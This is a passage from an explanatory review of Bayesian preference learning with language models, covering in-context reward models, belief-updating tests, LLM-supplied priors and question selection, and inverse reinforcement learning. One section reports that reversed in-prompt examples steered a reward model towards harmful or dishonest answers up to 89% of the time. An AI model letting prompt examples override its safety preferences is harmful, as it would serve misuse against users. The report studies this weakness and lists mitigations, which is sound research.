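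This optimum also assumes that the network can tell which answer won. Often the examples leave that uncertain. If a share p of the people who would give these examples prefer A, the same algebra puts the lowest average loss at

Beta(1 + pN/λ, 1 + (1 − p)N/λ)

The concentration is still 2 + N/λ, whatever p is. With λ = 1, sixteen examples give a τ of 18 whether they settle the question or have nothing to do with it. An ordinary posterior would be narrow in the first case and wide in the second. At the optimum, τ mostly counts examples, so it isn't a posterior concentration in the usual sense. The mean is closer to Bayesian, since it is the posterior prediction p pulled slightly towards 0.5. A trained network won't reach this optimum exactly, and its τ may come to reflect some real information during training, but the loss doesn't require it to.

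The penalty seems to improve predictions. Hong and colleagues reversed a share of the examples in the prompt and measured how often the model then followed the reversed preference on new pairs. They considered it ideal for the two shares to match, so that reversing 30% of the examples would reverse 30% of the choices. The table shows the average gap from that ideal on a safety dataset.

| Training method | 4 examples | 16 examples | 32 examples |
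|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry loss | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| New loss, no penalty | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| New loss, fixed penalty | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| New loss, penalty that shrinks with N | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.10 |

The penalty accounts for most of the improvement. Shrinking it as N grows helped with 32 examples but hurt with four, and four is closer to the number one person would supply.

However, a perfect Bayesian could do badly on this test. If 30% of someone's answers contradict the rest, and we believe she has one preference and sometimes makes mistakes, we should side with the majority on nearly every new pair, not on 70% of them. The test measures whether the model reproduces a mixture, which is useful for steering it but differs from inferring what one person wants.

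### What the examples contribute

RM-Bench tests whether a reward model can pick the better of two answers in chat, safety, coding and mathematics. The table gives the average accuracy of Hong and colleagues' model, which has four billion parameters.

| Examples in the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60.5% |
| 2 | 64.9% |
| 4 | 65.7% |
| 8 | 67.6% |
| 16 | 67.4% |
| 32 | 69.1% |
| 64 | 70.8% |

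Accuracy kept rising beyond 16 examples, the most that any training prompt contained. Chat accuracy improved most, from 48.2% to 70.1%, but the model needed 64 examples to roughly match a conventional reward model, which scored 70.2% with none. This is probably because RM-Bench has the same correct answers for everyone. A conventional model has already learned that standard, whereas this model has to infer it from the prompt.

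A language model that infers the standard from examples in its prompt can adapt when that standard changes, which a fixed reward model can't do. Hong and colleagues reversed all the labels in two datasets about safety and helpfulness, so that the examples favoured harmful or dishonest answers. As they added examples, the model increasingly followed the reversed standard on new pairs, up to 89% of the time.

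The result shows impressive adaptation but raises a safety concern. In Bayesian terms, the model's prior against harmful preferences is weak enough that a prompt can override it. The training data presumably contained few people who wanted harmful answers, so a model that had learned only how preferences varied in that data should have been hard to shift towards such answers. This model appears to have learned something more general, perhaps to prefer whatever resembles the answers marked as chosen. Hong and colleagues recommend restricting who can supply examples, monitoring for misuse and keeping safety filters active whatever preference the model infers.

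The examples can also convey an objective standard, such as correctness. With eight pairs of correct and incorrect solutions in its prompt, the model supplied rewards for training a smaller model in mathematics. The smaller model then solved 53.8% of test problems, compared with 50.4% for one rewarded for matching the known answers. This lead depends on λ, since the smaller model solved 50.2% when λ was 0.5 instead of 0.1.

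### Five rounds of choosing flights

A model can match people's choices more often without updating as Bayes' rule requires. To test whether a model follows the rule, we need a task where we can compute the correct posterior. Linlu Qiu and colleagues designed one in which an assistant recommends flights.

In each of five rounds, the assistant recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user picked. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The user is a program with a hidden weight for each feature, chosen from −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and it always picks the flight with the highest weighted sum. There are at most 625 sets of weights, so an exact Bayesian assistant can update the probability of each one. Even that assistant must sometimes guess, because identifying one set among 625 takes 9.3 bits of information and the four choices before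 the final round supply at most 6.3.

Qiu and colleagues trained one copy of a language model to give the flight the user chose, and another to give the Bayesian assistant's recommendation, including its mistakes. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, including Qiu, reanalysed these models in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (2026). For the nine-billion-parameter Gemma-2, the copy trained on the assistant's recommendations agreed with the assistant 84% of the time on new users. The copy trained on users' choices agreed 69% of the time, and the original model's agreement was near the 33% expected by chance.

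The assistant's imperfect guesses make better training data than the user's true choices because nobody could know in the first round what she wants, so her choice is partly noise that the model can't predict. The assistant's guess depends only on what the model has also seen. By the argument about the 1,000 readers, training on true choices should lead to much the same predictions with unlimited data, but that argument doesn't cover how soon, and training didn't get that far in this experiment. The measure also favours the copy that was trained to imitate the assistant.

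Tsvilodub and colleagues then used the activity in each copy's middle layers to estimate its beliefs about the user's weights. The estimates were closer to the true posterior for the copy trained on the assistant's guesses. The researchers also replaced that activity with a pattern representing a different belief, such as the belief that the user strongly prefers low prices. If a model uses its beliefs, its recommendation should change exactly when the assistant's would. The table summarises these tests.

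| Test | Trained on the assistant's guesses | Trained on true choices |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the Bayesian assistant | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Correct response to an inserted belief | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Agreement when exact arithmetic uses the model's beliefs | 0.86 | 0.78 |

The last row shows the results when the researchers put the extracted beliefs into the assistant's own formula. This barely helped the first copy, so its remaining errors come mainly from its beliefs. The second copy gained nine points, so its beliefs contained information about the user that it wasn't using. For both copies, the order of the earlier rounds made no significant difference, as Bayes' rule requires.

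These results show that a language model can learn something close to Bayesian updating for one small task. However, every user in this task follows the same kind of rule, never makes a mistake and cares only about four listed features.

### Updating too little and too much

Models without this special training are less reliable. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested models trained only to predict text. In one example, the model judges whether someone's favourite author is Shakespeare or Jane Austen after that person says they prefer reading social observers. The researchers measured the probability the model gives this remark coming from a fan of each author, then checked whether the remark shifts the model's odds on the two authors by the amount Bayes' theorem implies.

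Larger models were more consistent. The correlation between the shift implied by Bayes' rule and the actual shift was 0.66 for a Llama model with 1.2 billion parameters and 0.74 for one with 8 billion. But the shift was too small in every model. In the best case, a Qwen model with almost 15 billion parameters, the slope was 0.48, so evidence that should multiply the odds by 10 typically multiplied them by about 3. The test measures only consistency, so a model could pass it even if its assumptions about Austen's readers were badly wrong.

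In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) found the opposite error in some models. They tested seven open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, all further trained to follow instructions. In one task, the model sees coin flips one at a time and predicts the next. After eight heads in ten flips, a Bayesian with a uniform prior would give heads a probability of 0.75. Smaller models often stayed too close to 0.5, while larger ones often moved too far towards 0 or 1. The two studies used different tasks, and Samanta and colleagues cite evidence that instruction training makes models overconfident, which may explain part of the difference.

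A second task is closer to learning a person's taste. The prompt lists the average ratings that four types of viewer give a set of films, then up to 50 ratings from a new viewer. The model must predict her type and how she would rate another film. The films have no titles or genres, so the model can't rely on what it learned about them in training. The table shows the distance between four Qwen models' probabilities and the Bayesian ones, from 0 (a perfect match) to 100 (no overlap).

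| Parameters | Gap for viewer type | Gap for next rating |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 61.3 | 36.7 |
| 7 billion | 55.8 | 49.8 |
| 14 billion | 51.4 | 56.5 |
| 32 billion | 47.3 | 65.7 |

Larger models gave more accurate probabilities for the type of viewer but less accurate ones for her rating, probably because they were overconfident and put too much probability on a single rating. Telling the model which type it had just judged most probable improved some predictions and not others. Some gap is unavoidable because the Bayesian calculation used each type's full distribution of ratings and the models saw only averages, but that doesn't explain why the gap for ratings grows with model size.

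Gathering the evidence in conversation can bias the result too. In another task, models judged whether people who had described a quarrel online were in the wrong. Models that chatted with the poster gave a lower probability that the poster was at fault than models that read the same facts without a conversation. In larger models, this bias shrank as more facts emerged.

Real preferences also change with the situation. In *CUPID*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) give the example of a researcher who wants to emphasise classical methods in a paper with one colleague and computational methods in a paper with another. They built 756 histories of simulated conversations, in which a user reveals such preferences through feedback, and asked ten models to infer the preference relevant to a new request. At best, half of what a model inferred was correct, and no model inferred more than 65% of what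 it should have. Models that were better at inferring preferences also wrote answers that satisfied those preferences better.

All the models in these studies are from early 2025 or earlier, and the best current ones are far more capable, so the error rates are probably out of date. It is less clear that overconfidence has gone away, because larger models were more overconfident in the BayesBench tasks.

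### Do models read the labels?

A model can use the examples in its prompt without using the preferences they express. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, trained small reward models with people's comparisons in the prompt, then swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels without changing the text. The swapped examples describe someone with the opposite tastes, so most predictions should change. On average, only 14% of the initially correct predictions changed.

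The examples in the prompt did affect the models' predictions. On one dataset, UF-P-2, adding them raised accuracy on the training data from about 49% to at least 97%, but accuracy on new data was only 52% to 53%, barely better than guessing. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models relied on shortcuts, such as which questions a user had been asked before. A model could use these shortcuts to memorise its training users without learning anything that helps with new ones.

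Their alternative is a brief form of training on each person's examples, called test-time training. The program takes a weight matrix W inside the network and, for each example, records the activity that feeds into it at the end of the chosen answer, k⁺, and at the end of the rejected one, k⁻. It then updates

W ← W + η v (k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ

where η is a step size and v is a direction linked to higher reward. Afterwards the program can drop the examples from the prompt. If we consider a single layer, a new answer with activity k gains an amount of reward proportional to

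sum over examples of (k⁺ − k⁻) · k

The reward rises for answers that resemble the chosen ones and falls for those that resemble the rejected ones. Suppose the only example has k⁺ = (2, 1) and k⁻ = (1, 3), so k⁺ − k⁻ = (1, −2). The reward then rises by 1 for a new answer with activity (1, 0) and falls by 2 for one with (0, 1), which shifts the gap between them by 3. Swapping the labels changes that shift to −3. The labels must affect the update here because they set its sign.

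One step of Bradley-Terry training on a weighted-sum reward, starting with all weights at zero, would give the same sum apart from a constant. The method therefore resembles Meta Reward Modeling, which also takes one step from a shared starting point, but it adjusts a whole matrix instead of the weights on a couple of basis rewards. Training the network on earlier users makes this step useful, so the prior again comes from their data.

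With test-time training, swapping the labels changed 78% of the initially correct predictions. Accuracy on new pairs also improved. The table shows results for a Llama model with one billion parameters, and guessing would score 50%.

| Method | UF-P-2 | UF-P-4 | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model for everyone | 49.9% | 58.5% | 50.0% |
| Examples in the prompt | 51.9% | 60.1% | 56.0% |
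| Meta Reward Modeling | 70.7% | 62.3% | 57.4% |
| Test-time training | 74.5% | 64.6% | 62.5% |

All the users are simulated, and the results depend heavily on how researchers prepare the data. For example, a shared reward model scored 90.5% on Lee and colleagues' version of PersonalLLM and 50.0% on this one.

The 14% result is hard to reconcile with the model that followed reversed examples up to 89% of the time. That model was at least four times as large and saw up to 64 examples. Hong and colleagues also drew its training examples from one general pool instead of from separate users, so it had no users to memorise. Both results could easily be right, in which case the failure comes from how developers train a model to read examples, not from in-context learning itself.

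One of Wang and colleagues' own tests supports the same conclusion. They kept the test-time training but replaced its objective with one based on predicting the next word, which doesn't use the labels. Accuracy on UF-P-2 fell from 75.4% to 50.1% for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. Changing the weights alone didn't help, so the gain seems to come from making the calculation depend on which option was preferred in each comparison. Simple changes to the prompt didn't achieve this in their two models, but neither had much more than a billion parameters, and such changes might work in a larger model.

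## Language models as the source of priors and questions, from 2023

When a language model reads someone's comparisons in its prompt, it has to supply knowledge of what people tend to want and update that knowledge on that person's answers. Models often do the updating badly, but a few lines of ordinary code can do it well. In 2023, researchers therefore began to build systems that calculate the update explicitly and use the language model for work that used to need an expert, such as naming the attributes, proposing hypotheses, setting the prior and wording the questions.

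### Interviews and explanations

In 2023 Belinda Li and colleagues had a language model interview people about what they want, which they call generative active task elicitation. The model asks open-ended or yes-or-no questions, or invents a borderline case and asks the person to judge it. It then uses the transcript to predict the person's decisions on new cases. They tested this with real participants on content recommendation, moral reasoning and rules for valid email addresses. The answers were often more informative than instructions the participants wrote themselves or examples they labelled. Participants also said the interviews took less effort and raised considerations they hadn't anticipated.

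The interviewer has no posterior, so it picks each question without calculating which would be most informative. Kunal Handa and colleagues added a posterior in 2024. In their system, a language model lists features that might matter, and a Bayesian model keeps a distribution over their weights and selects the comparison with the highest information gain. The language model then phrases that comparison as a question in ordinary English. In their user studies, this worked better than earlier methods that used only a language model or only Bayesian question selection. The system resembles conjoint analysis with a language model in place of the analyst, and it likewise can't give weight to a feature missing from the list.

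MAPLE, which Saaduddin Mahmud and colleagues introduced in 2024, also learns from what people say about their choices. Suppose a driver picks a route that has less traffic, better scenery and fewer tolls than the alternative, and we think she cares about exactly one of the three. Her choice is equally probable whichever one it is, so each keeps its prior probability of 0.33. She then adds that she hates traffic jams. If she would say this with probability 0.8 when she cares about traffic, and 0.1 otherwise, the probability that she cares about traffic rises to 0.8. Learning this much from comparisons alone would have taken several well-designed ones. The gain depends on those two probabilities being about right, and MAPLE relies on the language model to estimate them. It also uses the model to favour questions that people will find easy to answer.

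### One cycle with hypotheses in plain language

*HyperTrace* (Shen, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps five weighted hypotheses about a chatbot user, written in plain English, instead of a list of features. The system learns from conversations in which the user sees several responses and picks one.

In one of their logged cases, the user asks for a recipe that uses tortillas, corn and canned salmon. She picks a concise recipe for a baked dish over a long-winded one and one for tacos. The language model first proposes hypotheses that might explain the choice. It then rates every response as if each hypothesis in turn were true, and the program converts the ratings into a probability for her actual choice:

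P(choice, given hypothesis) = exp(rating of the chosen response) / (the sum of exp(rating) over all the responses)

With two responses, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. The table shows the step for three hypotheses with equal starting weights, using invented ratings.

| Hypothesis | Rating of short bake, long bake, tacos | Probability of her choice | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants brief instructions | 2, 0, 1 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
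| Wants a baked dish | 2, 2, 0 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Enjoys background detail | 0, 2, 1 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

After her next choice, the language model revises or replaces each hypothesis, and the program multiplies the old weights by the new probabilities. If a few hypotheses hold most of the weight, the program resamples by copying high-weight hypotheses over low-weight ones. The language model then merges near-duplicates and fills the free places with hypotheses about some other aspect of the responses. When the conversation ends, the hypotheses go into a long-term memory, labelled by topic.

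These weights resemble a posterior, but the method departs from Bayes' rule because the language model rewrites the hypotheses after seeing the latest choice, and the program then scores them on that same choice. A hypothesis written to explain a choice will usually predict it well, and it also keeps the weight of its previous wording. This may be why the weights tend to stay close together. Their inequality averaged 0.168 over 300 rounds of scoring, on a scale where 0 means equal weights. Shen and colleagues found that repeated scoring gives similar results, but they note that this isn't evidence of calibration.

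The system predicted choices better than the alternatives. On 50 people from PRISM, it identified the response the user would choose 61.4% of the time after 20 turns of conversation. The best alternative, a running summary of up to ten bullet points, reached 54.4%, and putting the last five turns in the prompt reached 51.6%. In a version of the system that used less compute, withholding 80% of the choices lowered accuracy only from 58.8% to 55.7%.

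How much of this comes from the reweighting is unclear, because Shen and colleagues didn't report a version that left the five weights equal. Before each update, the language model also votes on whether the choice reveals anything about lasting preferences, and on PRISM it skipped about half of the turns. Among the changes they did test, removing this filter lowered accuracy to 50.5%, and removing the long-term memory lowered it to 54.9%.

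Users can easily inspect hypotheses written in plain language, but the information in them can also spread easily. One simulated user asked the system not to remember that he reads classics of African literature. The system recorded the restriction correctly, but it also wrote hypotheses from the same turn about his interest in postcolonial literature, and these ended up in his permanent profile.

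### Testing a description on the same person's answers

Holding back some choices is one way to avoid scoring a hypothesis on the choice that inspired it. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) do this in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, where each person has typically supplied 5 to 15 pairs.

The language model predicts which response the person preferred in each pair and explains why, and the program discards explanations that led to a wrong prediction. The program repeats this with ten random subsets of her pairs and keeps the set of explanations that best predicts the pairs held back. The model uses these explanations to write a short description of her, called a persona. The program then makes ten more attempts, now with the persona in the prompt, to find the most useful examples of her past choices. The final prompt contains the persona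 and those examples.

With so few pairs, a set of explanations can easily pass this test by luck. If only three pairs are held back, a set that is no better than a coin toss gets all three right one time in eight. If ten such sets are tested and their results are independent, the chance that at least one gets all three right is 74%.

The table gives the accuracy of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on pairs from PRISM and from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots.

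| Information the model has | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 56.7% | 54.4% |
| Persona only | 53.7% | 53.8% |
| Selected examples only | 62.0% | 57.8% |
| Persona and examples | 62.0% | 57.0% |
| No user information, but fine-tuned on many people's comparisons | 71.5% | 63.5% |

For this model, the whole gain came from the examples, and the persona alone did not help. Personas did help the eight-billion-parameter version on Chatbot Arena. Its accuracy rose from 53.7% to 59.2% when it wrote personas using instructions that the larger model had helped develop. The margins of error there are about four percentage points, so small differences mean little. Accuracy rose by about 0.8 points with each extra pair, and five pairs were enough to beat the model given no information about the user.

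In the last row of the table, using other people's comparisons again works better than using a description of this one person. The test isn't quite fair, because Ryan and colleagues selected pairs on which language-model judges disagreed, which makes it especially hard for such judges. But adding personas and examples to the fine-tuned model changed its accuracy by less than a percentage point.

### From stated trade-offs to a Gaussian prior

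If a language model has learned what people generally want, the most direct use of that knowledge is as a prior. *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) prompts the model for trade-offs rather than the weights in a reward function, because weights have no natural units and so there is no basis for choosing a number. For a Swiss traveller choosing between trains and cars, the model estimates how many francs she would pay to save an hour.

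Suppose the model answers 30 francs, or 0.5 francs a minute. The program measures every attribute in standard deviations across the options in the survey, and fixes the weight on cost at −1. If travel times have a standard deviation of 60 minutes and costs one of 40 francs, the weight on time is

−0.5 × 60 / 40 = −0.75

These two weights become the mean of a Gaussian prior, in which the weights are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1. A train that saves two hours but costs 20 francs more has an expected advantage of 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. If we were sure of the weights, we would predict that she takes it with probability 0.73. Allowing for the spread of the prior reduces this to about 0.65. From then on, the program uses her choices to update the prior by Bayes' rule, without the language model.

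Arcanjo and colleagues tested this on seven existing surveys, using 100 people from each. Most prompts included facts about the person, such as age and income. They compared the language model's prior with an uninformed prior, which has the same spread but is centred on zero, and with a hierarchical Bayes model fitted to between 284 and 1,204 other people in the same survey. The middle three columns show accuracy before the person has made any choices.

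| Survey | Uninformed prior | Language model's prior | Hierarchical Bayes | Lead over the uninformed prior as choices arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trips in London | 21.6% | 61.9% | 78.3% | Gone after one choice |
| Electric or petrol car | 48.5% | 53.5% | 66.0% | Gone after one choice |
| Beer | 35.1% | 48.2% | 54.0% | Gone after one choice |
| New cars, China | 36.3% | 43.6% | 50.1% | 1 to 3 points after one choice |
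| New cars, US | 33.6% | 52.3% | 64.1% | Still there after 12 choices |
| Swiss intercity travel | 25.8% | 62.5% | 70.3% | Still there after 6 choices |
| Credit cards | 51.0% | 62.7% | 74.5% | Still there after 11 choices |

On the three surveys where it lasts, the lead shrinks to between two and four percentage points. For trips in London, a single choice cancels a lead of 40 points, partly because the uninformed prior starts out worse than guessing. Averaging over weights centred on zero favours options with extreme attributes. The choices are also real journeys, and someone who drove once probably drives again. Even on the first three surveys, the language model's prior kept an advantage in log-loss, which scores the predicted probabilities and not only which option is ranked first.

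The language model's prior also learns more slowly than the hierarchical one because of its covariance. Suppose a person's choice raises the estimated weight they give a credit card's annual fee by 0.5. The language model's prior treats the weights as independent, so the estimated weight on the interest rate doesn't change. If a survey shows that the two weights have equal variance and a correlation of 0.8, a prior with that covariance raises the interest-rate estimate by 0.4. A survey also shows which attributes people differ on most, whereas the language model's prior assumes they differ equally on all of them.

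Arcanjo and colleagues confirmed this by replacing the covariance of the language model's prior with the hierarchical model's. For credit cards, accuracy before any choices barely changed, from 62.7% to 63.7%. After 11 choices it was 77.5%, compared with 70.9% with the original covariance and almost as high as the hierarchical model's 77.9%. Beer gave a similar result, and Swiss travel was the only case where the new covariance didn't speed up learning. So the prior's mean determines how good the first predictions are, and its covariance largely determines how much the system learns from each answer.

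Arcanjo and colleagues also tried two ways of getting the covariance from the language model, and both produced priors that were too narrow. When they asked it for a plausible range for each quantity, they had to widen the ranges about 16-fold before learning was as fast as with the simple prior. They also asked it for each person's trade-offs eight times and used the spread of the answers. This made the first predictions more accurate, at 70.1% for Swiss travel, but the prior was so narrow that later choices changed it little. The spread of one model's answers reflects how consistently it guesses, which has little to do with how much people vary.

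A hierarchical model needed data from between about 6 and 40 surveyed people to overtake the language model on log-loss. It needed about six at most to overtake it on accuracy, except for beer, where the estimate was 65 with a very wide margin of error. On most of the surveys, a prior based on the task description alone was worth almost as much data. Adding facts about the person raised accuracy from 46.8% to 61.9% for trips in London but lowered it from 65.9% to 62.7% for credit cards. The language model seems to contain a fair amount of information about what people in general want from a credit card, but little about how that varies with age, sex and income.

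When the same model predicted choices directly from its prompt, it was up to 18 points less accurate than the explicit prior and never significantly more accurate. The model was a compressed version of Qwen3-32B with its reasoning switched off, and seven other open models gave mostly similar accuracy. None of them was close to the best available in 2026, so a stronger model might make better guesses. On the other hand, all seven surveys are public, and the models may have been trained on published estimates from some of them.

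### Choosing the next question

A language model can also propose questions, but it is poor at choosing which one to ask. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) therefore has the model propose candidate questions and calculates the information gain of each. The model first generates a varied set of hypotheses, such as short descriptions of someone's taste in films. The program then estimates how probable the person's earlier answers would be under each hypothesis, and discards any hypothesis that makes one of them too improbable. It treats the remaining hypotheses as equally likely, and scores each question using the language model's probability for each possible answer under each hypothesis.

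Earlier systems of this kind assumed that a hypothesis about someone's preferences fully determines her answer, so they picked the question whose answer was hardest to predict. Like volume removal in robotics, this method can favour a useless question, such as one about her favourite ice cream when the aim is to learn which films she likes.

Choudhury and colleagues measured the effect of each part on the game of 20 Questions. The table shows how often GPT-4o found the answer.

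| How the system chose its questions | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model simply asked | 45% | 45% | 34% |
| The model chose from the system's candidate questions | 70% | 50% | 42% |
| Hardest answer to predict | 88% | 64% | 49% |
| Information gain, without discarding hypotheses | 25% | 52% | 19% |
| Information gain, with the full method | 93% | 86% | 64% |

Without the check against earlier answers, the calculation made results worse for animals and things. The model kept proposing hypotheses that contradicted those answers, so the program chose questions to distinguish between possibilities it should have ruled out.

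The check is a rough substitute for Bayes' rule. Suppose one hypothesis gives each of five answers a probability of 0.9 and another gives each 0.5. Bayes' rule would favour the first by about 19 to 1, but if both pass the threshold, the program weights them equally. This matters little when the target is an animal and most answers are clear, but more for tastes, where many hypotheses fit the answers loosely and a careless reply could eliminate the right one.

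The test on tastes showed a smaller benefit. The system asked each of 200 people, simulated by a language model, five multiple-choice questions and then recommended ten films, which the same simulated person rated. Its recommendations earned higher ratings than those of a model that simply asked questions, most clearly when a different family of language model played the person. Choosing the question whose answer was hardest to predict gave no improvement over simply asking.

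Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, return to a prior learned from other people. Their system, CAPE, decides how an assistant should explain something to a new user. Each task has 15 criteria, such as a conversational tone or formal definitions, and a typical user cares about two to four of them. CAPE learns from other users' complete profiles which preferences go together. It then asks the new user about five criteria, one at a time, and predicts the rest. If she strongly rejects a conversational tone, formal definitions become more probable, and CAPE asks about those next. CAPE uses a language model only to write the final explanation.

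The table gives the quality of that explanation on a scale where 0 is a generic answer and 100 is an answer written with her full profile.

| Method | Medicine | Mathematics | Social reasoning | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questions, average preferences | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 |
| Language model trained by trial and error to ask questions | 71.4 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 |
| CAPE | 77.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 |

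The trained language model is a weak baseline for CAPE because it did worse than asking no questions on three of the four subjects. In mathematics, it had learned to ask everyone the same questions. Bose and colleagues nevertheless emphasise how far CAPE beats it with about 12,000 parameters to its eight billion. The first row is a better baseline, since knowing only what people prefer on average gets more than 70% of the way to a fully personalised answer. Asking five questions adds four to six points.

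Choosing the questions well contributed only a little of that, since five chosen questions worked about as well as six random ones. The correlations between preferences mattered far more. Without them, accuracy stayed near the level of the population average no matter how many questions CAPE asked. All the users were simulated, so the correlations CAPE uses may be more regular than those among real people.

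### Asking people outright

In CAPE, the user says directly how much she wants each thing instead of comparing options. A rating on a five-point scale can supply up to 2.3 bits, while a comparison can supply at most one, and it is clear which attribute the rating concerns. But a direct question is wasted if she has no view on the matter. If three of the 15 criteria matter to her, five questions picked at random will cover only one of them on average. A comparison can vary several attributes at once, but then it is unclear which one decided her choice.

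What people say they want also matches their choices only loosely. PRISM's participants each wrote a sentence or two about what they wanted from a language model before they used one. Ryan and colleagues had another model judge whether these statements fitted the personas inferred from choices. With the largest model's personas, it found a strong match for 56% of people, compared with about 47% when the personas were paired with statements from randomly chosen participants. This suggests that a short statement written in advance leaves out much of what drives someone's choices. It doesn't show that people misdescribe themselves, because many of the statements were probably too general to identify anyone and some of the personas were probably wrong.

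Written descriptions were also an unreliable substitute for comparisons in the tests on insulin dosing. Facts about a person are even less useful. The 70-billion-parameter model was 53.9% accurate when given the demographic details of PRISM's participants and 54.4% accurate without them.

A Bayesian system can combine the two kinds of evidence by treating a statement as one more observation. Suppose the reader from the first example says that she likes short answers. If 90% of people who like them would say so, and so would 30% of people who don't care about length, her statement favours the first hypothesis by 3 to 1. Each time she picks the shorter answer, the odds shift by 1.6 to 1, so the statement counts for slightly more than two choices. If half of the people who don't care would say the same, perhaps because brevity sounds sensible, it counts for only slightly more than one. A system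 that instead treats her statement as certain will keep writing short answers even if she picks the longer one five times in a row.

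## Wrong conclusions from a wrong model of the person, from 2000

Bayes' rule shifts probability among the hypotheses it is given. It can't add the right hypothesis if that one is missing, or correct a wrong assumption about how people's choices follow from what they want. A system can therefore do every calculation correctly and still become confident of something false. Researchers have known about part of this problem since 2000, when they began to infer rewards from behaviour.

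### Many rewards, one behaviour

In the paper that introduced inverse reinforcement learning, Ng and Russell acknowledged that many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. In the extreme case, the reward is zero everywhere, so anything the person does is optimal because no action earns more than any other. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that Ng and Russell worked out which rewards fit a person's behaviour if she acts perfectly and the reward depends only on her current state.

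Much of the ambiguity is harmless. Take any reward function R₁, give every state s an arbitrary number Φ(s), and define

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where action a leads from s to s′. The new terms pay the person for entering a state and charge her for leaving it. Over a whole trip they cancel, except for an amount that depends only on where she started, so R₂ ranks every way of behaving exactly as R₁ does.

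Random mistakes help here, because how often someone makes a mistake shows how much that mistake matters to her. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that if people choose as Ramachandran and Amir assumed, all the rewards that fit their behaviour rank the alternatives in the same order. But this result requires unlimited observation and a correct model of how people choose.

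### Values or mistakes?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens if we don't know how someone chooses. They model a person as a reward function and a planner. The planner is everything that turns her wants into actions, including her biases. We see only the actions. The table gives five explanations for why someone pays for a gym membership and never goes.

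| What she wants | How she turns that into actions |
|---|---|
| To be fit | Plans sensibly, but overestimates her future willpower |
| Nothing | Does what she does, whatever she wants |
| To do exactly what she does | Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| To avoid doing exactly what she does | Always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| To be unfit | Acts as the first planner would for someone with the opposite wants |

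All five predict the same behaviour in every situation, so watching her for longer can't distinguish between them. If a robot believed the last one, it would help her avoid exercise.

Scientists usually prefer the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. A planner and a reward together generate her behaviour, so a program for both can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. The three middle explanations are close to this minimum, because each adds only a line or two to the program for her behaviour. The first also has to specify her biases in detail, such as how much an irrelevant number changes what she would pay for chocolate, and why the effect is weaker for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the sensible explanation is probably longer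 than the useless ones.

They offer this last step as a conjecture, and it is the weakest part of the argument. An explanation can tell us more without needing a longer program. If her behaviour comes from wanting to be fit and misjudging her willpower, the shortest program for the behaviour may work by simulating that. The useless explanations would then be slightly longer, since they would have to contain the same simulation. The argument also seems to prove too much. We could "explain" all of physics with a law that lists everything that happens, yet few people conclude from this that simplicity is no guide to the laws of nature.

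The reversed explanation is harder to dismiss. It differs from the first by only two minus signs, one on the reward and one on the planner, so it is about as simple. Simplicity therefore gives us little reason to infer what she actually wants rather than the exact opposite.

Modest assumptions about people may be enough to choose between these explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann hope so, and point out that people routinely agree about what others want, so they must share such assumptions. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) proposes assuming that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks and is reasonably good at getting what she wants. The second assumption rules out the reversed explanation. Alternatively, we could learn her biases on tasks where we already know her goal, then use what we learn to infer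 her goals on other tasks.

Shah and colleagues tried both approaches on simulated people in small navigation tasks, using a neural network to learn the planner. Learning the planner gave better estimates of the rewards than assuming the wrong bias. However, the network was only an approximate planner, and the resulting errors far outweighed the benefit.

Comparisons depend on a similar assumption, that people tend to pick the option they prefer. The Bradley-Terry model includes it by taking the reliability coefficient β to be positive. The answers can't confirm this assumption, because someone who likes long texts but picks the shorter one gives the same answers as someone who likes short texts. What we already believe about people makes it safe to ignore the first kind of person in most cases.

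### The reader who wanted sources

Suppose a reader cares only about whether an answer gives its sources. We show her 20 pairs of answers. In 16 pairs, only the shorter answer gives its sources, and in the other four, only the longer one does. So she picks the shorter answer 16 times and the longer one four times.

We use the same three hypotheses as before, which are that she likes short answers, likes long ones or doesn't care about length. None of them mentions sources. The odds of "likes short answers" against "doesn't care about length" are

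(0.8¹⁶ × 0.2⁴) / 0.5²⁰ ≈ 47 to 1

With equal priors, "likes short answers" has a posterior of 0.98. It also predicts her choices well, since she picks the shorter answer 80% of the time.

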